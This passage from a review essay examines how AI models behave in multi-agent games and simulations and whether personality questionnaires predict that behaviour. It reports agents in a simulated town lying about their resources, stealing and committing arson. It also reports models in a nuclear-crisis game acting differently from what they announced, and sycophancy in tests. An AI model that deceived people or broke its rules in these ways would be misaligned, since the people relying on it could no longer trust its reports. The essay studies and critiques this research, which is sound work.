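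Payne and Alloui-Cros describe each model's play with a "strategic fingerprint", which gives the model's probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. It is an "if … then" profile in which the previous round is the situation. The table gives fingerprints from two tournaments with a 10% chance of ending after each round.

| Model and opponents | Both cooperated | Only the opponent defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
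|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, mostly simple programs | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, mostly language models | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly simple programs | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly language models | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, mostly language models | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

The models behave alike once both players are cooperating, since the first column hardly varies, but they differ after a defection. When an opponent exploited it, Claude cooperated again in the next round 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini in the same tournament. After successfully defecting itself, Claude usually went back to cooperating, while Gemini defected again about five times in six.

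Suppose two copies of one model are playing each other, one of them defects once, and both then follow that model's probabilities from the tournament with mostly language models. By a rough calculation, two copies of Claude would need about 3 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, two copies of GPT-4o mini about 12, and two copies of Gemini nearly 50, although no match could last more than 30.

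The calculation assumes that only the previous round matters, but the table suggests otherwise. GPT-4o mini forgave 16% of defections when most of its opponents were simple programs and 47% when most were language models, with the same prompt and the same chance of the game ending. The models could see up to 20 earlier moves, and they may well treat a habitual defector differently from a partner who has defected once. A fingerprint therefore depends on the opponents as well as the model. The models' order is more stable than their exact rates. GPT-4o mini forgave defections more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash in all five tournaments where they met.

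OpenAI's models also cooperated more often in all seven tournaments, but the gap ranged from about 2 percentage points to more than 90. When a match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated in 63% of its moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 85%, close to GPT-4o mini's 88%. The two generations of Gemini therefore differed from each other far more than the newer one differed from GPT-4o mini. Zhao and colleagues found that working style also changed between generations, so a behavioural fingerprint, too, is specific to a model version.

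The gap was largest when each round had a 75% chance of being the last, so most matches lasted one round. Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 96%. Gemini grew from 2 players to 16 out of 24, while GPT-4o mini died out after the second phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini is ruthless and adaptable and that OpenAI's model is too trusting.

The difference could also reflect competence. The prompt asked for the highest score, and cooperating was a poor way to get it. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end, then argued that cooperation could build trust for later rounds. Gemini considered the length of these short matches and still cooperated in only one of its coded explanations, where it had miscalculated the expected length as 4 rounds instead of 1.33. Its ruthlessness may therefore have depended on calculating the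 match length correctly. The moves alone can't show whether GPT-4o mini had a tendency to cooperate or reasoned badly about short matches.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the main tournaments only once, with small models that are now old, and Claude took part in only one of them. The thousands of moves make the differences within a tournament fairly certain, but they don't show how much the populations would differ in a second run.

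### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave newer models a more complicated game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intended action, and then chose an action. The announcement, or signal, didn't have to match the choice. Actions were steps on a 30-step ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the steps but not their scores, which included 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 175 for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 850 for threatening major cities, and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The player who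 chose the higher step generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the player holding more territory at the deadline won. Claude's median peak, the highest step it reached in a typical game, was about 850 in both conditions. GPT-5.2's was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. The table shows each model's average action and number of wins, not counting wins against itself.

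| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without deadlines and six of its eight games with them (75%). If those six wins had been spread at random across all twelve games, all six would have fallen in games with deadlines about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. The win rates also add less information to the escalation scores than they seem to, because the rules rewarded the player who escalated further. A restrained player was bound to do badly in this game, which doesn't show that restraint would fail in a real crisis.

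These results support both distinct characters and a strong effect of the situation. Without a deadline, models with the same instructions behaved very differently. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to 850 and finished in 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went above 125. In games with deadlines, the three models' average actions were almost equal, between 180 and 200, so those games alone would not have revealed the difference. GPT-5.2 stands out for how its behaviour changes between the two conditions. A tester who studied only open-ended games would have called it restrained and seriously misjudged how it acts under a deadline.

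Payne also compared the models' signals with their actions, counting the two as matching if they were within 50 points. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. When they didn't match, GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced, and Claude more often did more. Payne describes Claude as cunning because it matched its signals in 84% of its actions below 200 but exceeded them in 60% of its actions above 500. Sorting by the action taken exaggerates this pattern, though. An action near the top of the ladder can easily exceed its signal but has little room to fall short of it, so even a model that chose its signals at random would show some of this pattern.

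Part of Gemini's supposed character came from the prompt. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", partly because it wrote about its own unpredictability as a tool. But the game assigned each side a persona, and the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with a decision style that was "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated that phrase word for word when it described its own style. All three models played both leaders, and Payne reports that their patterns persisted in either role. This is a reasonable basis for attributing the differences in escalation to the models, but Gemini's remarks about itself are weak evidence for its default persona. Its failure to act as it had signalled half of the time is better evidence.

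A bigger problem is that the design can't separate the effect of a deadline from the effects of other differences between the scenarios. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts of power, while two of the four scenarios with deadlines involved the survival of the nation or its government. In one of these two, the leader was told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, and in the other, that all options had to be considered despite the taboo on nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 may have responded to such sentences more than to the deadline.

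One scenario with a deadline concerned mineral rights, so the stakes were economic, yet GPT-5.2 still reached 450 to 725, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended games. This is weak evidence that the deadline mattered, because the scenario also stated that the winner would take everything. Some other games may allow a better comparison, since they seem to keep the scenario but remove the time limit. Payne quotes GPT-5.2 from turn 40 of a game about the minerals, well past the 15-turn deadline, and mentions earlier games in which nothing enforced the deadline, so GPT-5.2 held back despite being told that survival required a first strike. However, these games are not among the nine open-ended games in the tournament, and the paper gives no separate figures for them.

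Payne suggests that RLHF explains GPT-5.2's restraint. Human raters tend to reward diplomatic answers, so the model may have learned to avoid escalation even when a game rewards it. On this view, training sets a high threshold for escalation, which the model can still cross when defeat approaches. As further evidence, he points out that GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war (step 1,000). It reached that step twice, but only because the simulation randomly raised its choices of 950 and 725 to represent accidents. Its explanations also stressed hitting military targets and avoiding cities.

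The idea is plausible, but these games offer little support for it. Payne himself notes that outsiders don't know the details of the training and that differences between the underlying models could have the same effect. GPT-5.2 also wasn't the only model to stop short of the top step. Claude never went above 850, and Gemini deliberately chose 1,000 in only one game. Claude's developer trains its models to be harmless, yet Claude threatened cities in most of its games. If training caused the difference, it must have been something specific about how each company trained its model, and a tournament between finished models can't reveal that.

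None of the three models ever chose any of the eight steps that would have given ground, even when losing. This could be a shared disposition, but several scenarios included a warning that appearing weak would bring a cascade of defections or challenges, and a player who believed it had good reason not to concede.

Payne finds striking parallels between these personalities and those in the earlier tournaments. One parallel holds for OpenAI, whose models were the gentler players in both studies when the future was long, but the other results conflict. Gemini adapted most to a short future in the prisoner's dilemma, while OpenAI's model stayed the same. In the nuclear game, GPT-5.2 changed when time was short, and Gemini's average action hardly moved. Claude was the most forgiving player in the first study and a confident escalator in the second. A developer's name is therefore a poor guide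 to how its next model will play. The results don't prove that any one model lacks a consistent character across games, because the models came from different generations and the games differed in many ways.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

A two-player game has a short list of moves and ends after a few dozen turns at most. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, studied ten agents that shared a town for 15 days. The researchers' employer, Emergence AI, built the platform. The town has more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, which let agents talk, write, trade, hug or punch each other, and set fire to buildings. Agents have lasting memories and assigned roles such as engineer or conflict mediator. They can make proposals at the town hall, which pass with 70% of the vote. Agents die if they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them.

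Akkil and colleagues compared five such worlds with the same roles, rules and starting resources. In four of them, all ten agents ran on one model. The fifth had three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents still had tools for the first three. Violations in the table are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson, as a share of all actions.

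| World | Survivors out of 10 | Violations | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | Moderate number, between 55% and 85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | Few proposals, high approval |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | None |
| Mixed | 3 | About 1.4% (237 in all) | More than any other world, approval near 55% |

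The Grok world ended within four days amid violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke any rules, but they didn't coordinate or vote either. Since nobody voted to remove anyone, they must have run out of energy. This looks more like a lack of competence than a character trait. Gemini's agents all survived even though they kept breaking rules at a steady rate until the end, so survival doesn't show that agents obeyed the rules.

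Agents in the Claude world committed no punches, thefts or arson, but they did lie to each other, which a count of those crimes alone would miss. Akkil's team used another language model to find possible deceptions, then checked them against the records of votes, actions and credits. In the Claude world they confirmed 18 cases, more than in any other world, in which an agent lied about its resources, typically by claiming to have no credits left and begging for one. Some of the difference is due to time, because Claude's agents had 15 days and Grok's had fewer than four. Grok's four confirmed cases amount to about one a day, much the same as Claude's rate.

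The 98% approval rate is also ambiguous. Akkil and colleagues describe this world as having strong, deliberative government, but their own scale classifies any rate above 85% as rubber-stamping. Ten copies of one model will tend to support the same proposals, so their agreement may reflect their similarity more than the quality of their deliberation.

### What changed when models lived together

The two Claude agents in the mixed world committed three violations in 8,168 actions, compared with none in the Claude world. Akkil and colleagues interpret this as "normative drift", meaning that agents move towards the norms of those around them. If the ten agents in the Claude world were equally active, they took about 40,000 actions and would have committed about 15 violations at the same rate, so the increase may be real. But all three violations, two of them thefts, came from one agent in one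 run, and could all have resulted from a single quarrel.

By contrast, confirmed deceptions by Claude agents fell to zero in the mixed world, where Gemini agents accounted for 10 of the 12 confirmed deceptions. If the two Claude agents had lied as often as those in the Claude world, they would have produced three or four. The numbers are small and the team describes its search as uneven, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't fit the simple explanation that mixing with worse-behaved agents made Claude's agents more deceptive.

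Grok provides much better evidence that an agent's behaviour depends on the agents around it. Its violations fell from 4.6% of actions among other Grok agents to 0.4% in the mixed world, where three Grok agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions. At the earlier rate they would have committed about 105. Akkil and colleagues attribute the fall to the more peaceful majority around them. Most of the violence in the Grok world may instead have been retaliation, which provokes more retaliation when every neighbour responds in the same way. Both explanations attribute the change to the other agents.

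Agents running on the same model also differed considerably. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed world accounted for 216 of the 237 violations. One of these two broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions, while the third Gemini agent did so in 0.6%. Their roles, memories and the agents they met could all have contributed to the difference.

Comparing simulated worlds gives fewer independent observations than the number of agents suggests, because agents remember how others treated them and one early event, such as a fire, might change everything that follows. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the overall outcome was consistent, but they present only one representative run per world and don't show how much the runs varied. They also chose the run, the measures and the platform themselves. However, they have released the prompts and logs, and they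 warn against using the results to rank models.

The models weren't equally capable either. Akkil and colleagues describe them as cheaper variants suited to long runs. That is true of Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 belongs to Anthropic's middle range, above its small Haiku models. Greater ability might explain part of the difference between the Claude and GPT-5-mini worlds, especially in survival. It explains the violations less convincingly, because GPT-5-mini's society, the weakest, committed far fewer than Gemini's.

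### Should safety tests cover the model or the whole system?

Akkil and colleagues argue that safety tests for long-running agents should assess the whole deployed system, including the other agents, the environment and how they affect one another. They cite a 2024 proof by Wolf and colleagues that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, a long enough hostile prompt can bring it out, so training alone can't guarantee safety. They also point to the mixed world, where agents behaved differently from copies of the same models in single-model worlds.

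The proof establishes that such a prompt exists, but the argument also depends on other agents writing it in an ordinary deployment, which the proof does not show. The mixed world is more relevant. Agents there committed 237 violations. If each had broken rules at the same rate as in its own model's world, there would have been about 385: 276 from Gemini, 105 from Grok, 4 from GPT-5-mini and none from Claude. Single-model tests would have correctly predicted that Gemini would commit most of the violations and Claude almost none, but they would have been badly wrong about Grok.

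In this run, mixing the models made the town less violent than those tests would have predicted. Akkil and colleagues instead emphasise the danger that a model that is safe alone may become unsafe among others. In the violation records, their evidence for this is mainly Claude's three offences.

The survival results support their argument better. All ten agents survived in both the Claude world and the Gemini world. The mixed world had five agents on those two models, but only three of its agents were alive at the end, so at least two of the five had died. The single-model results gave no reason to expect this. An agent's survival depends on who supplies it with energy, who attacks it and what the town decides, and none of these is a property of its model.

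The environment also directly determines which actions agents can take. They could burn buildings only because the platform gave them a tool for arson. Akkil and colleagues recommend that software check whether an action is allowed before carrying it out, whatever the agent claims or intends. This protection works equally well for cautious and reckless models, provided somebody has foreseen the harmful action. It would not have stopped the false claims of poverty, which agents made in ordinary messages.

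However, assessing whole systems takes a lot of resources, and the results are hard to reuse. There are more than a million ways to assign four models to the town's ten roles, and a company whose agents deal with other companies' agents doesn't control the combination. Testing single models takes fewer resources and would have identified the worst-behaved model here, so it makes sense to do that first. But single-model tests aren't enough, because agents running the same Grok model were among the most violent in one town and among the more peaceful in another.

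## Do models' answers to personality tests predict what they do?

Running a simulated town of agents for 15 days is slow and expensive, while a personality questionnaire takes minutes. Researchers have therefore given language models many of the tests that psychologists wrote for people. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) note in *Personality Without Persons?* that people now use the results to compare systems and to support claims about governing them. If the scores predicted how agents behave, researchers could use them instead of watching agents at work.

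### How a model takes the test

Most of these studies measure the Big Five, which are the broad traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One common test, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 short statements, which the respondent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements describe the opposite of a trait, so the researcher subtracts those ratings from 6 before averaging the ratings for each trait. This keeps someone who agrees with everything from scoring high on every trait.

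To test a model, the researcher puts each statement and the rating scale into a prompt, and a program extracts the number from the reply. Some statements make little sense for software, so Tosato, Helbling and colleagues wrote an adapted version of the test for *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025), replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects".

Models also sometimes refuse to answer, or reply that a statement doesn't apply to an AI. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) presented each item up to five times and still got no usable answer to 13% of items, ranging from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek V3.2. They counted the first usable answer, so a model's score can include ratings it gave only after several refusals.

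A personality test is reliable if it gives nearly the same score when repeated, and valid, in the sense used here, if the score predicts behaviour. Reliability is easier to achieve. A model might agree every time that it does a thorough job, because its training favours that answer, and still skip the software tests when it fixes a bug.

Low reliability also limits how strongly two measurements can correlate. If $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of the questionnaire and $r_{yy}$ that of the behavioural measure, the correlation between them should not exceed

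$$\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

apart from chance. For a single run of an agent, a typical reliability is about 0.16, the median ICC that Zhao and colleagues found for functional features. Even a perfectly reliable questionnaire could then correlate with behaviour at no more than 0.40. A weak correlation with single runs is therefore poor evidence against a questionnaire, as Epstein argued about single acts in people.

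### How repeatable are the scores?

Shao and colleagues provide the best evidence that models' answers to questionnaires are repeatable. They gave nine models seven questionnaires, totalling 157 items, on subjects including the Big Five, moral judgement and attitudes to social hierarchy. Each model took the whole set five times in English and five times in Chinese. A classifier trained on four of the five rounds identified the model from its ratings in the remaining round 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

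Most models rated themselves as cooperative, conscientious and emotionally stable, and disagreed with statements that supported dominating or harming others. But these flattering answers still differed enough for the classifier to tell the models apart. Two Claude models gave almost the same answers, while two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash gave clearly different ones.

The language of the test also affected the scores. In Chinese, the models tended to put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, and less on fairness. They also tended to report more extraversion but less agreeableness and emotional stability. The size of the change varied between models, so a ranking of models in one language may not hold in the other. Kimi K2 left 34% of the items unanswered in English but only 6% in Chinese. But a classifier trained on the English answers identified up to 78% of the Chinese ones, so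 much of each model's profile was preserved across languages. Shao and colleagues ran these tests in April 2026. Some scores also changed when they reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, but they did this two months later, and the providers might have updated their models by then.

Tosato and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They tested 29 models, six of them only in a comparison of reasoning settings. They used the Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness, with the questions in 250 different orders. They set the temperature to zero, so differences in a model's answers came almost entirely from the question order. Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a typical standard deviation above 0.3 points per question.

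This variation is fairly small. A model that answered 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth would have a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging over the eight to ten questions for each trait would usually reduce the variation further. The order of the questions could matter much more for smaller models, whose answers varied more.

Other changes had mixed effects:

- Rewording the questions made the answers of models above 50 billion parameters more variable than reordering alone, although only four models were that large.
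- Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made those large models steadier and the smaller ones much less steady.
- Letting a model reason before it answered usually increased the variation. Tosato and colleagues explain that the model wrote different justifications in different runs, which led it to different ratings.
- The adapted statements gave answers about as unstable as the originals, so the instability doesn't come only from asking software about human feelings.

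The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Shao and colleagues sent every item as a separate request, so no earlier question could influence the answer, and they kept the wording fixed in their main test. The high repeatability they found mostly shows that models give similar answers when asked the same question again. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found both stable and shifting scores. Scores hardly varied over five trials under neutral conditions, but they changed when the prompt described a particular location or event.

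Another group led by Gregory Serapio-García has tried to establish whether such tests are valid for models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes the group's work on 18 models as the first scientifically validated personality test for chatbots. According to Tosato and colleagues, an early version of this work showed that the tests can be as reliable for models as for people, but only with particular prompts. The group also found that models can change the personality they mimic, and a member quoted in Gates Cambridge's *'Personality test' shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* says that they do so reliably, depending on the user. A questionnaire can be a valid measure of the personality a model is portraying without predicting what the model will do as an agent.

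### Comparing self-reports with behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *The Personality Illusion*. They first gave six small models, before and after alignment training, the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and pursuit of goals. They repeated each item 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

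After alignment training, the models described themselves as more open (by about 1.5 standard deviations), more agreeable (0.5) and less neurotic (1). Their answers also varied significantly less on every trait except agreeableness. The traits correlated more as they do in people, and models that reported more self-regulation also tended to report more conscientiousness and less neuroticism. Based on the questionnaires alone, training seemed to have given these models a stable personality.

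Han and colleagues then gave twelve trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four tasks based on psychological experiments:

1. Risk-taking: the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
2. Social bias: the model matched words for two social groups, such as typically Black and typically white names, with positive and negative words.
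3. Honesty: the model answered factual questions, some about invented things, and stated its confidence before and after reviewing its answer. One score compared its confidence with its accuracy, and another compared the two statements of confidence.
4. Sycophancy: the model gave its view on a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The score measured whether it changed its answer to agree with the user.

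Research on people predicts how each trait should relate to these behaviours. More self-regulation should go with less risk-taking, for example, and more agreeableness with more sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models may match the human direction more often. The small Llama and Qwen models matched it 43% to 50% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, GPT-4o 68% and the largest Qwen model 82%. Only the largest Qwen model's result was clearly better than chance, and with twelve models, one such result could be luck.

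Self-reports and behaviour may still be related in ways that don't follow the human pattern, since 24% of associations were significant and chance alone would make only about 5% significant at the usual threshold. However, repeated outputs from one model aren't fully independent, which can make chance associations look significant.

The method also made it hard for the questionnaires to predict behaviour. For each model, Han and colleagues tested whether runs with a higher self-rating also showed more of the corresponding behaviour, but alignment training had made the self-ratings steady, which left little variation to predict from. A developer choosing between two models needs to know instead whether the one that describes itself as more cautious behaves more cautiously.

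Finally, Han and colleagues told the models to adopt an agreeable or a self-regulated persona, then tried to detect the persona from the results. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had been given the agreeable persona by roughly 37 to 80, depending on the prompt style. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied those odds by at most 1.4. The self-regulated persona also changed the self-reports but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

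Assigned personas do change behaviour in some other tasks. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with three models in which agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation. Cooperating is closer to the ordinary meaning of "agreeable" than abandoning a moral judgement because a user disagrees is, so the choice of task may explain part of the difference between the results.

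### Agents that contradict their own answers

People can disagree about which behaviour a questionnaire on broad traits should predict. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) partly avoided this problem by asking agents for their opinion on a topic and then having them discuss it, a method they call Latent Profiling. Each agent received a demographic persona, and some were also told to hold a firm view. A short survey then measured each agent's preference and openness to persuasion, both from 1 to 5. The researchers paired agents to cover every combination of scores, and each pair discussed one of nine topics, such as taxes, remote work, or Coca-Cola and Pepsi. Another language model rated how far the pair agreed at the end, from 1 to 5.

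Mooney and colleagues derived six hypotheses from research on people and tested them on nine open models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B.

| Expected from research on people | What the agents did | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with more distant preferences agree less | Average agreement fell from 3.76 to 1.90 | Yes |
| More open agents agree more | They did | Yes |
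| Instructions to hold a firm view reduce agreement between opponents | Agreement rose by 0.20 | No |
| A shared dislike unites two agents as much as a shared liking | Agreement was 2.6 for dislike and 4.8 for liking | No |
| The topic makes no difference if both agents hold the same view | The topic changed agreement by up to 0.71 | No |
| Opponents with little openness agree least | They agreed more than other opponents | No |

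Most of the nine models passed the two simpler tests, but at most one model passed each of the other four. The survey answers therefore partly predicted the conversations, since agents with similar preferences agreed more. But they failed where a researcher would most want to rely on them, such as in predicting what two stubborn opponents will do.

The result for shared dislikes may partly reflect the automatic rating, because a judge could mistake two speakers' hostility to a topic for hostility to each other. These were also small models playing assigned personas, so their failures are weak evidence about the default persona of a large model. But the agents' errors were systematic. Opponents drifted towards agreement even when they had described themselves as closed to persuasion, a tendency their survey answers didn't reveal.

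Self-reports can also miss a change in behaviour. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing characters with pronounced traits described themselves almost the same way at turn 18 of a conversation as at turn 6. Over the same turns, observers' ratings of how strongly the character showed fell by 2.7 to 4 points, depending on the prompt format.

### Asking about particular behaviour

Questions about a particular act may predict behaviour better than questions about general traits. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) uses items based on the theory of planned behaviour, which concerns people's intentions to perform specific acts. For the card task, the items name the task and the number of rounds and ask about a cautious or a gain-seeking strategy. The study compared self-reports with behaviour in two ways. For honesty, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.53, well above the usual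 figure for people. For sycophancy, they were 0.47 and −0.07, which the study classes as "priming", so the self-report may have influenced the behaviour rather than revealed a lasting tendency.

For implicit social bias, the correlations between self-report and behaviour were −0.59 and −0.66, so anyone who took the answers at face value would choose the wrong model. The self-reports are still informative, but only to someone who has already measured the behaviour and knows to reverse the score.

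Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, also tried to test behaviour closely related to the questions. They turned statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice. Each situation had two courses of action, one that fitted the statement and one that went against it. The researchers told 25 models to recommend one, and sampled 20 answers per situation at temperature 1.

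The models' stated values predicted their advice poorly. For example, they often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. Yet their advice was consistent. Even where human raters split evenly between the two options, models gave their most frequent recommendation more than 91% of the time on average.

This consistency shows only that a model gives similar answers when asked repeatedly, and it doesn't necessarily distinguish one model from another. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families, an average of at least 83% of the answers favoured the same option. And a model that advises a user to act on impulse won't necessarily act impulsively itself when it has tools to use.

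### Self-reports and real tasks

Zhao and colleagues compared different models with one another, which Han and colleagues' method largely did not do. They correlated the six behavioural factors from the models' trajectories with the same models' Big Five scores. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Some of the factors resemble Big Five traits. Zhao and colleagues matched "energetic" with extraversion, "responsible" with agreeableness, and both "planful" and "deliberate" with conscientiousness. The correlation between extraversion and "energetic" was 0.07 (p = 0.58), and between conscientiousness and "planful" it was 0.12. The strongest correlation in a matched pair was −0.20, between agreeableness and "responsible". Models that rated themselves as more agreeable used slightly less, rather than more, of the cooperative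 language that defines the factor.

The published p-values imply that about 65 models were tested. With that many models, unrelated scores would produce an average correlation of about 0.10 by chance, so the observed 0.11 is almost exactly what one would expect if questionnaire answers were unrelated to behaviour. In people, the correlation is usually around 0.30. Zhao and colleagues averaged each model's behaviour over many runs, so the unreliability of single acts can't explain the result.

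The evidence is weaker for any one pair. With 65 models, a measured correlation of 0.07 is compatible with a true value between about −0.18 and 0.31, so a link as strong as the human one is barely possible. The pairs also match only loosely, since an agent that narrates its checks isn't quite what psychologists mean by an extravert. The unreliable labels behind the planful and deliberate factors would make any real correlation look weaker. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they administered the questionnaire, and wording, order and language can all affect the scores.

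Still, the results from experiments, advice and real tasks all indicate that a developer can't infer a model's character from a Big Five questionnaire. A high score for conscientiousness is no reason to expect an agent to check its work. More specific questions may be better predictors, but developers would have to compare the answers with the model's behaviour on each kind of task before relying on them.

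Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. Their data can't support this, because they measured only questionnaire answers. In Zhao and colleagues' records, models that announced their plans in one type of task tended to do so in others, even though their self-rated conscientiousness barely predicted which models did this.

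## How much of an agent's behaviour does the prompt decide?

Developers who want an agent to behave differently usually rewrite its prompt first, because this takes only minutes. A prompt can influence an agent in at least three ways. It can present the task as a particular kind of story, such as a medical emergency or a business deal, or assign the agent a persona. It can also include a written identity with memories, which the harness stores in files and adds to the prompt whenever the agent runs. GPT-5.2 behaved differently under deadlines, which suggests that the story can strongly affect behaviour, but Payne's scenarios differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

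### One task, three stories

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, avoided this problem by building three text games with the same structure. The agent plays a student investigating a disease outbreak, a support engineer with a faulty computer system, or a detective looking for a stolen diamond. Each game has four stages, six locations and four kinds of action (reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around). The agent can use each source of information only once per stage, and between stages the game clears everything from the agent's context except the last answer. The games don't match perfectly, because the IT game has five characters while the others have seven, and the detective game has 15 documents instead of 12.

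The prompt also assigned one of ten personas, such as a methodical reader, a hands-on experimenter or someone who likes to learn through conversation. Each description was about 80 words and stayed the same in every game. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B each played seven scenarios per game, repeating each scenario three times with every persona, for a total of 1,890 sessions. The table gives the average share of an agent's actions that went into reading and talking.

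| Action and model | Disease | IT | Mystery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Llama 3.1 70B | 21% | 52% | 36% |
| Reading, GPT-4o | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Reading, GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 63% | 46% |
| Talking, Llama 3.1 70B | 39% | 8% | 21% |
| Talking, GPT-4o | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Talking, GPT-OSS-120B | 30% | 6% | 14% |

For each model and kind of action, Wang and colleagues calculated how much of the variation came from the story and how much from the persona. The measure is

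$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of squared differences between each observation and the overall average. $SS_{\text{factor}}$ is the same sum after replacing each observation with the average for its story or persona. For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variation as the persona. The one exception among the four actions was moving around on Llama, where the persona explained 25% of the variation and the story 21%.

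The three models responded similarly to the stories. All of them read most in the IT game, talked most in the disease game and ran the most tests in the mystery. The story accounts for 93% of the variation among the nine reading averages, the model for 7%, and the interaction between them for less than 1%. For talking, the figures are 92%, 6% and 2%. The model effect is small but consistent. In all three games, GPT-OSS read more than GPT-4o, which read more than Llama. A tester could use any one game to rank the models correctly by how much they read, but would be badly wrong using it to predict how much they would read in another.

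The habits didn't always help. Agents that read more in the IT game succeeded more often (a correlation of about 0.34). In the disease game, GPT-4o did worse the more it talked (−0.29), while Llama did slightly better (0.18). In the mystery, GPT-OSS did worse the more it tested (−0.25).

Wang and colleagues call these tendencies "narrative priors" and trace them to pre-training text, in which medical stories are full of consultations, IT stories full of documentation and crime stories full of forensic work. They offer three pieces of evidence. First, all three models showed the pattern, although two of them are from OpenAI. Second, they built a fourth game about a problem in a restaurant kitchen and predicted that agents would talk more in it than the average for the other three. GPT-4o's share of talking was 21.3%, compared with an average of 17.7%, but this was an easy test, since a new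 game with no special associations would have a fair chance of being above the average. Third, they replaced verbs such as "talk" with meaningless codes. GPT-4o's share of talking in the disease game then rose from 31% to 52%, so the effect doesn't depend on the verbs themselves. But they didn't examine any training text or test a model that had only been pre-trained, so alignment training could also have contributed.

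### Which personas survive a change of story?

Within one game, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But a classifier trained to recognise the ten personas in one game identified them in another only 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Wang and colleagues conclude that most personas influence behaviour only within a single story.

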